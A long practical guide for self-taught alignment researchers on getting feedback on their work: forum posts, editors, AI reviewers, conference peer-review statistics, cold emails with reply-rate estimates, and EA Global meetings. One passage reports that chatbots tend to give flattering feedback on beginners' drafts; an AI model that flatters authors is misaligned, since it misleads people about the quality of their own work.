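Wentworth's career is a good argument for posting. He quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things and got his first grant for alignment research about a year later. By 2021 he was setting his own research agenda, publishing most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and expecting to earn around $90,000 that year. He thought most newcomers who wanted a grant would need a similar online record, because it lets funders see that a stranger understands the problem and has a real plan. He advised them to explain the reasoning behind their strategy as well as the results,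 and to start with examples.

He had advantages that a beginner may lack. He had written a fair amount on LessWrong before he quit, and he says his undergraduate courses were a lot like a PhD programme. He was also writing before language models filled the queue with new posts. His advice on funding is five years old. People who posted for a year without success are less likely to publish a guide, so his story shows that someone can build a career this way, but not how likely that is.

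In 2023, a professional AI researcher who could work on alignment only as a hobby asked on LessWrong how to find collaborators. The researcher had ideas they hadn't seen in any alignment paper, and thought it perverse that academia's inefficiency kept them from getting proper feedback. A mirror of the site shows only two comments. One recommended an online alignment course, partly because it gives participants access to a large, active Slack group.

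That was a sensible answer, but nobody gave feedback on the researcher's ideas because the question didn't contain any. Readers could only suggest where else to go. If the researcher had posted one idea in two paragraphs, with a reason it might fail, readers would have had something to criticise. They might still have ignored it, but writing it would have taken little more than an evening.

### Do the forums keep outsiders away?

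Even careful comments on a LessWrong post come from LessWrong readers, who critics worry have too much in common. Transformer describes a small, close community in which people can mistake groupthink for truth. It also reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

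The developer could easily repeat existing work without knowing it. Academics may have studied how a prompt's mood changes a model's answers long before anyone called it steering, and forum readers who haven't read those papers either won't be able to tell her. If five of them like her post, those aren't five independent opinions on whether the work is new, because all five have missed the same papers.

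Academics can comment on learners' posts on LessWrong, but the site's other content may deter some of them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some claims popular on LessWrong lead established researchers to conclude that its users are confident and know very little. The publication Transformer notes that the site also hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", which may put off professors interested only in the technical research.

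Defenders of the forums point out that the alternatives are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. The AI Alignment Forum team said they built a forum because they thought immediate publication, easy sharing and ratings from many readers would serve a young field better than journals. Forums are also free to read, and people without degrees can post alongside professionals. Formal peer review has problems too, including overworked reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

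Posting on a forum can bring feedback sooner than submitting to a conference, which matters to a learner who wants to know this month whether to continue. But a forum can be open to everyone and still attract only one sort of reader. According to Krueger, AI safety researchers outside universities don't publish in academic venues partly because they already work with everyone they want to talk to, which is hardly true of an unaffiliated learner.

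A developer who posts her result on a forum can also send the link to people who don't use the forum. Before posting, she could spend an hour searching academic papers for the result under other names, such as "sentiment" or "emotional prompts". Afterwards, she could send the post to someone who works on those topics and has never used LessWrong, and ask whether it has been done before.

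## Having a draft reviewed before or after publication

Feedback on a forum post depends on who happens to open it. A learner can also ask someone to review a draft, or submit it to a conference or journal that will assign reviewers. It is best to get a review before posting, while mistakes are still private, but a review of a published post can be just as useful.

An editor can make a learner's draft clear enough for other people to judge, but usually can't say whether the result is right or the direction is worth pursuing. A language model is most useful for finding errors. Referees, the researchers who assess papers for conferences and journals, look for errors and also say whether the work matters. One paper isn't enough for any of them to tell her much about whether she is good enough to go on.

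### Editors on the forums

LessWrong pays a professional editor, Justis, to comment on users' drafts. He explains in *PSA* (2025) that anyone with at least 100 karma can press a button in the post editor to open a chat with him. The service is free, and he aims to answer within about a day. He corrects typos and grammar, and also says whether a post is clear, makes sense and suits LessWrong. There is no fixed limit on requests, and in four years the site had asked only one person to slow down.

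Justis offers the same service on the EA Forum to users with at least 200 karma. A first-time poster has no karma, so she can't use either service when she may need it most. She could earn some by commenting on other people's posts. Anyone can ask the EA Forum team about a draft, although they may reply more slowly and in less detail.

Both announcements date from 2025. Both forums still seem to offer the service, but LessWrong has since rearranged its post editor, so the button may have moved. A learner who can't find it can ask the site's team.

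An editor could notice that the developer's title overstates her results, or that she gives the score without the vector as 31 in one paragraph and 34 in another. Justis has edited in this online community for about a decade and says he can follow most technical drafts. That doesn't make him an interpretability researcher, and he may not know that the first token can distort her averages. One user commented on his announcement that Justis had pointed out several of their bad habits, which improved everything they wrote afterwards. This is encouraging, but people who found the service useless had less reason to comment.

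Justis thinks good human editors are still better than language models, which in his experience miss subtle inconsistencies and change an author's meaning when they reword a sentence. He admits he may be biased and suggests trying both.

### Language models as reviewers

AAAI, a large general AI conference, tried adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 meeting. The Alignment Journal, a new journal whose founders have surveyed such experiments, reports that the AI reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and took under 24 hours.

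In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine quality measures. The AI reviews' advantage was largest in finding technical errors, raising points nobody had considered and suggesting better presentation. Among reviewers, 46.6% said the AI caught problems that people would struggle to catch, but 49.4% said it missed problems that people would have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the report on the pilot, also reports that the AI misread some equations and tables, wrote more than readers wanted and struggled to identify the most important problems.

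These figures come from people's opinions of the reviews, so they don't show how many of the reported errors were real. Authors also had a reason to prefer the AI reviews, because only human reviewers could score a paper poorly or recommend rejecting it. Still, the pattern suggests that the developer should take a model's objections to her formula seriously and give less weight to its claims that her project is novel or important. The Alignment Journal lists judgements of novelty and significance among the AI reviews' typical weaknesses.

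In a smaller study, The Unjournal, an organisation that collects evaluations of research, compared human and machine ratings of about 33 to 45 papers. According to the Alignment Journal's summary, ratings from the strongest models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, agreed with human ratings about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Smaller and older models did much worse. The results are very preliminary, and with so few papers the true agreement could be a good deal higher or lower.

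Agreement of this kind also can't rule out excessive praise, since a model that gave every paper two points too many could still rank the papers exactly as a human would. *2024 virtual comments* (2024) described chatbots' feedback on drafts as tending to be flattering or obvious. Newer models may well be better, and complaints about the AAAI reviews were more often about nitpicking. But the AAAI system was built to review papers, and a chatbot may behave differently when a beginner shows it her own work. So Nanda's trick of telling the chatbot that somebody else wrote the draft still seems worthwhile.

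Too much criticism is also a problem, because an author learns little from an objection if the model objects to every draft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reports a serious error in 90% of flawed drafts and 70% of sound ones. If the author thinks her draft is as likely to be flawed as sound, a report of a serious error has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.3, and should raise her estimate that the draft is flawed only from 50% to 56%. She needs to check the particular error before she can conclude much more. If the model reports no serious error, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.30, and her estimate should fall to 25%.

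### Choosing and using an AI reviewer

RoastMyPost is a free tool that runs separate checks on a blog post's facts, spelling, links, arithmetic and reasoning. Its maker warned at launch that it raised many false alarms. One early user found that it marked a post's main thesis as false and cited as proof the arguments the post was trying to rebut. The tool was using older models at the time. It can still catch a learner's dead link or wrong percentage, but its reports are a list of things to check. The team may read documents that users mark as private.

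Paid services promise something closer to a referee's report. Refine, for example, charges $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour. The Alignment Journal says people generally consider Refine's reports much better than those of standard chatbots. However, the journal's founders know of no systematic independent comparison of these services, and they aren't sure that any of them improves enough on a leading model given a good prompt, so it makes sense for a learner paying for herself to try the prompt first.

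She should give the model the code and all 100 answers along with the write-up. Nobody could have found the developer's scoring mistake without opening her notebook, and a model that sees this material at least has a chance. She could ask for the two most likely reasons why the result is wrong, and a test of each. The limit of two makes the model choose, which the AAAI reviews did badly, and she can use the tests to find out whether it is right.

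It also helps if a learner writes down her own doubts about the draft before reading an AI review of it. The Alignment Journal plans to show its referees AI reports only after they have submitted their own, because they might otherwise concentrate on the points in those reports.

A model might also help when the developer and a commenter disagree. Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025), whose proposal the Alignment Journal summarises, argue that checking somebody else's review is easier than reviewing a paper, and that deciding between two people who have both made their case is easier still. Their evidence, which includes experiments on one real conference rejection, is limited. But the developer needs only a few minutes to paste both arguments into a model without saying which is hers.

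LessWrong lets an author's AI agent comment inside a draft if the author gives edit permission to anyone with the link. That permission also lets the agent change the text, so a newcomer should tell it only to comment, then make the corrections in her own words to stay within the site's rules on model-written text.

### Conferences and workshops

Authors submitting to the 2021 NeurIPS conference had to remove anything that might identify them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Reviewers therefore couldn't see whether an author had a university or an employer.

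Authors submitted their papers by 28 May, saw the first reviews on 3 August and learned the decision on 28 September. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews by August. Each reviewer summarised the paper, assessed its originality, quality, clarity and significance, and gave it a score from 1 to 10. Reviewers were also asked for constructive suggestions if the authors hadn't dealt properly with the limitations of their work.

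Reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. A 2 meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper, and even a 3 meant they hadn't carefully checked the mathematics. An author who can see this rating should read it before the criticism.

A two-page account of a weekend's work isn't ready for NeurIPS review, and the reviewers are unpaid and had 9,122 submissions to get through in 2021. The developer can get some of the benefit by reading the reviews that NeurIPS publishes for accepted papers. She can look up a few papers on steering vectors and see which controls the reviewers asked for. If three of them complained about prompts written by a language model, she knows to fix that problem in her own work.

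Conference reviews also depend on which reviewers are available. In October 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on training AI systems through rewards, began accepting papers year-round. The journal explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, it chooses them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. A learner with a paper on reinforcement learning can now submit it there without waiting for an annual deadline.

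A workshop, a smaller meeting often held alongside a conference, is usually a more realistic place for early work. The Alignment Journal's founders complain that workshops filter papers poorly, are expensive to attend and don't provide a formal publication. Weak filtering makes it easier for a beginner to get in, but it also makes acceptance weak evidence that the work is sound. Workshops differ in how long they take and how much their reviewers write. Before submitting, a learner should check whether authors receive written reviews and whether somebody has to attend in person, because travel may cost far more than the experiment did.

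### The Alignment Journal

On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal, which is dedicated to alignment research, was open for submissions. Its published requirements don't include an affiliation, but authors must first post a preprint in a standard public repository. MacKinlay and colleagues hope the journal will bring together researchers from universities, AI companies and independent organisations, and they plan to make it free for authors and readers.

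The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. Its early plans suggested $500 to $2,000 per review, plus a bonus for finishing before a nominal four-week deadline. The four weeks don't include the time needed to find reviewers. Around the launch, the journal's home page listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers yet. The journal is too new for anyone to know how long authors will wait.

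The Alignment Journal would almost certainly return the developer's paper without reviewing it. The journal looks for claims that would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark. It rejects interpretability results that only describe what somebody found in a model, along with benchmark papers and most essays about research agendas. This excludes much of what beginners produce, including good work, so a rejection at this stage is almost no evidence about whether an experiment is sound.

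She would have a better chance with a general argument about her method. For example, she might prove under what conditions subtracting one set of averages from another isolates the intended trait, and when it also picks up other differences between the prompts, such as accepting an offer. The journal says it would like more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work. But a proof like that would take much longer than a weekend, and she may prefer to post the experiment on a forum.

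The journal also plans to use software to look for errors that an editor can easily verify. If the software proves accurate, the journal may automatically return papers with an explanation of the problem and an invitation to fix it and resubmit. Authors would then get feedback even if no referee read their paper.

### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to find out how much a decision depends on who makes it. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment and reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second without telling the reviewers about it.

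| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers. They disagreed on fewer than that, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. The 2014 experiment alone is too small to establish that figure. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 62% of the papers accepted that year would have been accepted again. The 2021 result makes a figure near half more credible.

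These experiments give real numbers for a likelihood ratio, which measures how much one committee's rejection should change the estimated chance that a second committee would accept the paper. In 2021, the second committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. The first committee had rejected 50.6% of the papers that the second accepted and 85.1% of those that the second rejected.

likelihood ratio of a rejection = 0.506 / 0.851 = 0.59

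A rejection therefore lowers the chance that another committee would accept the paper from about 23% to 15%. An acceptance raises it to 49%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.494 / 0.149, or about 3.3. Both figures apply to an average submission. A beginner's first paper probably starts with a lower chance, and reviewers may find a fatal error that makes the calculation irrelevant.

Authors tend to overestimate their chances of acceptance. When the 2021 organisers asked authors to predict the chance that their paper would be accepted, the median answer was about 70%, but only about a quarter of papers were accepted. Someone who was 70% sure will feel that they have learned a lot about their work from a rejection, when much of their surprise comes from having predicted too high a chance.

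The 2021 organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed, and 48% of their answers described the paper as a borderline case with no real dispute. In other cases, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS eventually rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them. A set of referees can therefore miss a serious error, so their silence about the developer's scoring code doesn't prove that it works.

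The 2021 experiment was also flawed because some authors replied carefully only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have made the committees disagree more. Stricter selection wouldn't have reduced the disagreement. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers its committees chose for talks and spotlights, the other committee would have turned down 88.8% of them. Very selective programmes may have a similar problem.

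Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, to opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. They also compared the quality scores of the 2014 submissions with how often later papers cited them. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers, so reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. Citations are a crude measure of quality, though. One rejected paper was later cited more often than all but two of the accepted ones.

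Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, though that correlation was also only 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about papers that explain their main ideas clearly. If so, an editor may help the developer more than the list of typos suggests.

### Does peer review mostly guard status?

Some researchers think peer review exists mainly to decide who belongs. A physicist with a few published papers recalled getting one useful comment from referees, about a typo in an equation, while all the other comments were about whether the work deserved to be accepted. The physicist later became more hopeful that review could work if people did it well.

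The NeurIPS results are evidence that reviewers respond to the work and not only to the author's status. In 2021, reviewers couldn't see the authors' names, yet the two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. The 2014 scores also somewhat predicted which rejected papers other researchers would later use.

The reviewers may still have been responding partly to status, because names aren't its only sign. A reviewer might recognise a famous group's style or be impressed by an experiment that needed a lot of computing power. If both committees shared that prejudice, they would agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the simpler example of two committees that choose papers by counting the references. Their decisions would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't show which papers were good.

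The complaint is more convincing when applied to how people use acceptances. Half of the accepted papers got in partly because of which committee reviewed them, yet employers treat a paper at a leading conference as a mark of quality. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by counting such papers, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky decision makes up a large part of the record.

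Neither experiment measured whether the comments helped authors improve their work, so neither can show whether the physicist was unlucky or typical. The AAAI survey is more relevant, and its participants rated the AI reviews better than human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. Conferences can also improve human reviews. At ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, a language model privately flagged vague or mistaken comments in more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. The Alignment Journal reports that 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews, and that people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

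The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers see who wrote a paper, so an unknown author would lose the protection of anonymity that NeurIPS gives. However, an author whose paper was rejected could choose to publish the exchange with the reviewers. Readers could then judge for themselves whether a reviewer had dismissed the developer's work without engaging with it.

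## Cold emails to researchers

Unlike an author whose referees are chosen by a conference or journal, a learner who sends a cold email can pick the reader who knows most about her question, but it is hard to get that person to answer.

### What an answer costs the researcher

The developer would like someone who has built steering vectors to look at hers. To her this is a small favour, but the researcher may get 30 emails like it in a week. To illustrate with invented figures, if each email asks a question that takes a minute to answer, the researcher can answer all 30 in half an hour. If each sender wants comments on a two-page write-up, at 20 minutes apiece, all 30 take ten hours. Mentoring just one person for an hour a week over three months takes about 13 hours, and the researcher has to decide whether to promise that time to a stranger.

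A short question about a researcher's own paper takes them little effort to answer because they already know the paper and don't have to read unfamiliar code or form an opinion of the sender.

Neel Nanda writes that he gets lots of cold emails and that many aren't very effective. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, he said there is a decent chance he will reply if he can do it within a minute. He needs a strong reason to spend longer, because he gets more email than he has time to answer. When people ask him for mentorship, he tells them that he mainly mentors through MATS. He gives everyone that answer, so it isn't a judgement of their work.

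Some people are much more generous with their time. In *Strangers calling*, Sam Anschell describes brief calls or meetings with about 550 people over three years, and short written exchanges with about 1,000. At 15 minutes each, the calls and meetings alone would have taken about 138 hours. Anschell considers the time well spent, but says none of these conversations clearly caused a career change. Many of the messages came from people who had lost jobs in international development, and Anschell's job is fairly junior. A senior alignment researcher with a queue of technical questions may be less open.

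### How often researchers reply

Nobody appears to have published data on how often alignment researchers answer cold emails from unaffiliated learners. Published response rates for other senders with other requests range from under 5% to 67%.

Eugene Vinitsky, a researcher who traces almost every good opportunity in his research career to a cold email, says that a 10% response rate "wouldn't be unusual". His own rate used to be about 10%, and he now estimates it at 25%. These are one person's estimates, and he has become better known since then.

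Vael Gates, who emailed AI researchers while a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, recalls a response rate usually under 5% among people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. But Gates was offering to pay for interviews about AI and its future, not asking for feedback, and accepting meant giving up time for a conversation. Gates thinks those who accepted were mostly friendly and sociable, with time to spare and a wish to help or to earn the money.

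Professors often answer cold emails from prospective students. For *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed more than 6,500 professors at leading American universities, posing as prospective students who wanted ten minutes to discuss research opportunities. Within a week, 67% of the emails had received a reply, though fewer than half of the professors agreed to meet.

Smirnova, Shannon and Teplitskiy had less success with a similar request in *The effect of trainee career intentions on mentor’s interest in the trainee* (2025). In December 2022 they emailed 2,442 American scientists in microbiology and immunology, posing as a student with an excellent academic record. Of the 2,202 emails that arrived, 805 (37%) got a reply within about two months. In a random sample of those replies, slightly more than half of the scientists agreed to talk. That comes to about one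 agreement for every five emails delivered.

Professors have a reason to read emails from prospective PhD students, because they need to recruit some. The students invented for the study also looked like good candidates, and "sorry, I'm not recruiting" counted as a reply. A learner who wants comments from somebody at an AI company has less to offer, and a polite refusal wouldn't help her.

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the closest match to the developer's situation. Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their authors' code, and he emailed their authors with questions about 50 of them. He got a reply for 52% of those 50 papers, but he emailed every author of a paper before giving up on it and needed only one to reply. If each paper had three authors who replied independently, the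 reply rate per email would be only about 22%. Raff was also a professional researcher, and he made these attempts between 2012 and 2017, before language models made it easy to write to everyone.

A learner with a short, specific question might therefore plan on 10%, without putting much faith in the number.

### How many emails to send

If every email has the same chance of a reply, and the replies are independent, then:

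chance of at least one reply = 1 − (1 − response rate)^(number of emails)

At a response rate of 10%, ten emails give 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The number needed rises quickly as the rate falls.

| Response rate | Chance of a reply from ten emails | Emails needed for about a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 25% | 94% | 8 |

The replies probably aren't independent, though, because the same person is sending much the same text. Suppose the developer is equally likely to have written a good email, which 20% of people would answer, or a confusing one, which nobody would. Her average reply rate is still 10%, but her chance of getting at least one reply from ten emails is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 45%. She would do better to send three or four, wait, and rewrite the email before sending more.

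She will probably do better with a few tailored emails than by sending the same message to 60 people. Vinitsky thinks generic emails that give him no reason to help have almost no chance of a response, and if he does reply to one, it will probably be with advice on how to write a better cold email. Suppose she has five hours, and tailored emails have a 10% response rate while generic ones have 0.5%. She could write ten tailored emails at half an hour each, for a 65% chance of at least one reply, or send 60 generic ones at five minutes each, for a 26% chance.

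Mass mailing lowers the response rate for other senders too. If a researcher has time to answer ten emails a week and the number arriving rises from 100 to 200, the response rate falls from 10% to 5%, even if the emails are just as good. Research funders may be facing a similar problem. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), 12 funders received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. An email takes much less work than a grant application, so the number of emails researchers receive could have risen more, but nobody seems to have counted them.

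### Emails written by language models

Alignment researchers have said little in public about AI-written email. Nanda warns in his guide that it is often quite easy to tell when a model wrote something, but he is talking about research write-ups.

People in other fields have been blunter. In *Bad advice to aspiring students*, Zaman (2026), a professor at Boston University, complains that nearly all the emails he now gets from prospective students in South Asia have "uncanny similarities". He found that most of these students were using generative AI. Colleagues in Pakistan told him that students like it partly because it prevents grammatical errors, but Zaman thinks they should work on their language instead. A learner working in her second language could write the email herself and have a model point out the mistakes. Any mistake she misses will probably do less harm than an opening sentence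 the researcher has already seen many times that month.

A model can also make an email look personal. The writer Robin Sloan describes AI-written promotions that connect the sender's project to the recipient's own work, often to obscure parts of it, so praise for a little-known paper no longer shows that the sender has read it. Some senders are themselves AI agents. Simon Willison traced how one found the programmer Rob Pike's address and emailed him in December 2025, and Frank Landymore reported on an AI ethicist who heard from an agent about his published work. The developer should include something the recipient can check, such as a number she got by rerunning the paper's code.

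### An email, line by line

Suppose the developer finds a paper, also invented, about a "friendliness vector" that the researchers built in the same way as her happiness vector. She could write to its first author:

> Subject: Question about the prompts in your friendliness paper
>
> Hi Dana,
>
> Did you check whether your friendly prompts contained more people saying yes than your hostile ones? I ask because a happiness vector I built makes a small model agree with more false statements, and the effect shrinks when I remove prompts where somebody accepts an offer. I'm a software developer learning interpretability on my own. I reran your notebook last week and got 71% where you report 72%. My write-up is at [link] if you're curious, but you don't need it to answer. Thanks for reading.

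Dana can see from the subject line that the email is about her own paper. Smirnova and colleagues used "Prospective PhD student interested in your work", which could have gone to any researcher, and more than a third of their delivered emails went unopened.

The question comes first because Nanda advises senders to assume that a busy person may stop reading at any point. If Dana stops after one sentence, she can still reply "no, but we should have" or "yes, see Appendix C". The second answer would slightly embarrass the developer, who should therefore search the whole paper before sending the email.

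In the next paragraph, the developer explains why she wants to know and shows that she has already run the obvious test. Vinitsky jokes that the right level of specificity is one divided by how established the sender is. A well-known researcher can simply ask "want to chat about steering?", but the developer needs to give more detail. Vinitsky also likes emails that make him feel he is one of the few people who could answer.

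Next, she introduces herself. Nanda wants senders to tell him the most impressive things about themselves, because he has to decide quickly whom to answer. He suggests that senders who worry about boasting explain that the list is meant to help the recipient prioritise. A contribution to a useful open-source library often interests him more than membership of a particular lab, which helps people who don't have a lab. The developer's successful rerun serves the same purpose as such a contribution, and she doesn't need to apologise for not having a degree in the subject.

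Nanda likes emails with one paragraph and a link to a longer document that he can open if he is interested, but he won't read a 3,000-word email.

She doesn't ask for a call, or for comments on the write-up. If Dana answers, she can ask something larger in her second email, when she is no longer a complete stranger. (*Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* covers requests to meet at a conference.)

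### Choosing whom to write to, and following up

Nanda encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email somebody else. People tend to choose a team's leader or the eminent professor at the end of a paper's author list, who get the most email and have the least time. He recommends writing to first authors instead. A first author has usually run the experiments, so they are more likely than their supervisor to remember details such as how they chose the prompts. For mentorship, Nanda suggests junior people, since even someone who joined his team in the last six months can teach a newcomer a lot.

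Junior people may be more receptive to cold messages, but the evidence is limited. In a survey by the MIT Communication Lab, graduate students and early- and mid-career professionals rated their receptiveness at 7.5 out of 10 on average, while managers averaged 4.5. Only 24 people answered, two of them managers, and the survey was aimed at the aerospace industry. People who dislike cold messages may also have ignored the survey. Smirnova and colleagues found that scientists at more prestigious universities replied slightly less often, though the result was statistically weak.

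A famous researcher is still the right person to email with a question only they can answer, such as why they abandoned a method they invented. An introduction from someone they know would help. If a researcher has left a thoughtful comment on the developer's forum post, the developer could ask them who else should see the post and whether they would pass it on.

If nobody answers, the learner can send one reminder after a week or two, as a reply to the original email so that the question is included. Everyone who answered the MIT survey's question about follow-ups thought they were fine, although most early- and mid-career respondents would accept only one. Vinitsky says people forget the emails they ignore and won't hold them against the sender unless the sender was rude or got angry about not getting a reply.

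When a researcher does help, the developer should tell them what happened. Only about 10% of the people Anschell spoke or wrote to came back with news or further questions, and Anschell finds such updates motivating. A message like "I wrote new prompts as you suggested and the effect disappeared" takes a minute to write and gives the researcher a reason to answer the developer's next question.

### Offering work instead of asking for time

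A learner can also email a researcher a finished piece of work that is useful to the researcher. This is much easier to accept than an offer like "I'd love to help with your research", which requires the researcher to think of a task, explain it and check the result.

The simplest example is a bug fix. The developer once counted every answer beginning with "Yes" as agreement, so she knows to look for the same mistake in other people's code. If she finds it in Dana's script, she can send the 12 answers it miscounts, a two-line correction and the new value of the main result. Dana can check this in a few minutes, and it doesn't matter to her whether the developer has a PhD.

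A replication takes longer but can produce better feedback. If the developer reruns Dana's experiment on a different model and gets 40% where the paper has 60%, Dana will want to know why. She may find a mistake in the developer's code, which is the kind of correction that unaffiliated learners struggle to get. The developer should still begin by asking about missing details, such as "Did you sample at temperature 0?", rather than by saying that the result doesn't replicate. When Raff couldn't reproduce a result, he rarely suspected that it was false. He more often blamed unclear notation, a missing step, or an unreported setting.

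The work can take much longer than expected. Raff's longest replication took four and a half years, on and off. The developer could limit herself to replicating one result in one weekend, and write to Dana only after getting something to show. If she proposes work that she hasn't started, she has to intend to do it, because Vinitsky calls it manipulative to send such an email without planning to follow through.

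### Why silence says so little

One beginner commented on Anschell's post that they had spent many hours on their outreach emails but still had mostly ChatGPT to talk to. Anschell replied that the lack of replies didn't reflect on them, because people who work in technical roles or on catastrophic risks tend to work especially long hours.

Smirnova and colleagues emailed scientists using software that recorded whether each recipient opened the message. Of the 1,397 emails that arrived but got no reply, 804 (58%) were recorded as unopened. Such software can miss some openings, but most of the scientists who didn't reply had apparently not seen the message, so their silence was not a judgment of it.

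The sender's name can also affect the response. When fictional students in a study by Milkman and colleagues asked for a meeting the following week, 74% of those with white men's names got a reply, compared with 64% of the others. The gap almost disappeared when they asked to meet the same day. Vinitsky says that people with names like his get better responses, and that he doesn't know how to fix this.

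Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of recipients would answer the developer if her experiment were sound and 8% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio for one unanswered email is 0.88 / 0.92, or about 0.96, so she should lower her confidence in the experiment from 50% to 49%. The real difference in reply rates may be smaller, since a recipient who hasn't opened her notebook can't tell whether the experiment works.

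When an author doesn't reply, the paper itself may be hard to reproduce. Raff replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied to him, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied missing details, or authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. A learner who can't reproduce a result and gets no reply shouldn't assume that the failure is her fault.

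She can learn something about the email from several silences in a row. In the earlier example, she was equally likely to have written a good email, which 20% of people would answer, or a bad one, which nobody would. Ten silences in a row would happen 11% of the time with the good email and every time with the bad one, so after ten she should be about 90% sure that she sent the bad one. She can test the email by showing it to a friend for ten seconds, taking it away, and asking what the sender wanted to know.

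## One-to-one conversations: conferences, office hours and career advising

A one-to-one meeting gives learners half an hour to ask questions and follow up on answers they don't understand, whereas a message may go unread. Learners can arrange meetings at a conference if the organisers admit them and the other person accepts. Some researchers also hold office hours for people they choose to invite. Career advising is free, but advisers select the people they talk to.

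### Getting into a conference

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, a series of conferences for people in the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement organise regional versions called EAGx. Each conference lasts two or three days, and attendees spend much of that time in one-to-one meetings. The 2026 EA Global events were planned for San Francisco in February, London in May and the US East Coast in October or November, and one application covered all three.

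Admission is easier than many people assume. The organisers accepted 84% of 3,460 applicants in 2024, according to their post on the EA Forum. They mainly look for an understanding of effective altruism's core ideas and for plans that the conference could help with. They may turn away someone who writes "I plan to start an AI safety organisation" without giving details or relevant experience. In her application, the developer could describe her steering-vector experiment and the decision she faces about it. If effective altruism is new to her, an EAGx event is a better place to start. EAGxAustralasia, in Melbourne from 27 to 29 November 2026, welcomes newcomers.

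Cost may be the bigger obstacle. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* gives a default ticket price of $500, though students and people looking for work can request a free ticket. Most EAGx events have a free option. According to EA Global's *Travel Support*, help with transport and accommodation is meant for people who earn less than $50,000 a year, with some exceptions, and the organisers can't approve every request. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their EA Global tickets because they couldn't afford to go.

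Attending a conference online is cheaper than going in person, but it may not be a good substitute. At EA Global London in 2021, in-person attendees reported about ten new connections each and virtual attendees reported 2.4, though the virtual attendees may have been less keen to meet people.

If the developer spends $1,200 on a ticket, a train and a hotel and has eight meetings, each meeting costs her $150. She might have got some of the same answers by email for free. EA Global also covers global health and animal welfare, so only some attendees can help her. She gets access to Swapcard, the app with the attendees' profiles, only a week or two before the event, when it may be too late for a refund. Before paying, she could email the two researchers she most wants to meet and ask whether they are going.

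### Asking a busy attendee for a meeting

Attendees use Swapcard to propose a time and place and send a short message. Popular people's slots fill up, so it makes sense to send requests as soon as the app opens.

Neel Nanda and Jemima explain in *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* that busy attendees try to estimate how much good a conversation would do. They suggest that a message include a sentence or two of background, one to three pieces of evidence of the sender's potential, what the sender wants help with, why the recipient is suited to help, and a concrete question. Nanda counts personal projects as evidence, and even a record of steady self-study, because it suggests conscientiousness.

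The developer might write to an invented researcher called Priya:

> Hi Priya, I'm a software developer learning interpretability in my spare time. I've built a steering vector that makes a small model agree with more false statements, and I've reproduced a published result on a similar vector to within a point. I have four free weekends before I apply to programmes. Could you help me decide whether to spend them finishing this or starting something new? I read your post about abandoning a similar project, but couldn't tell what convinced you to stop. How would you check whether my vector changes what the model treats as true, or only makes it say yes?

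Priya can see that the conversation would affect a real decision and that she won't spend it repeating her own post, which Nanda and Jemima consider a poor use of a meeting. If she has no free slots, she can still answer the last question in the app.

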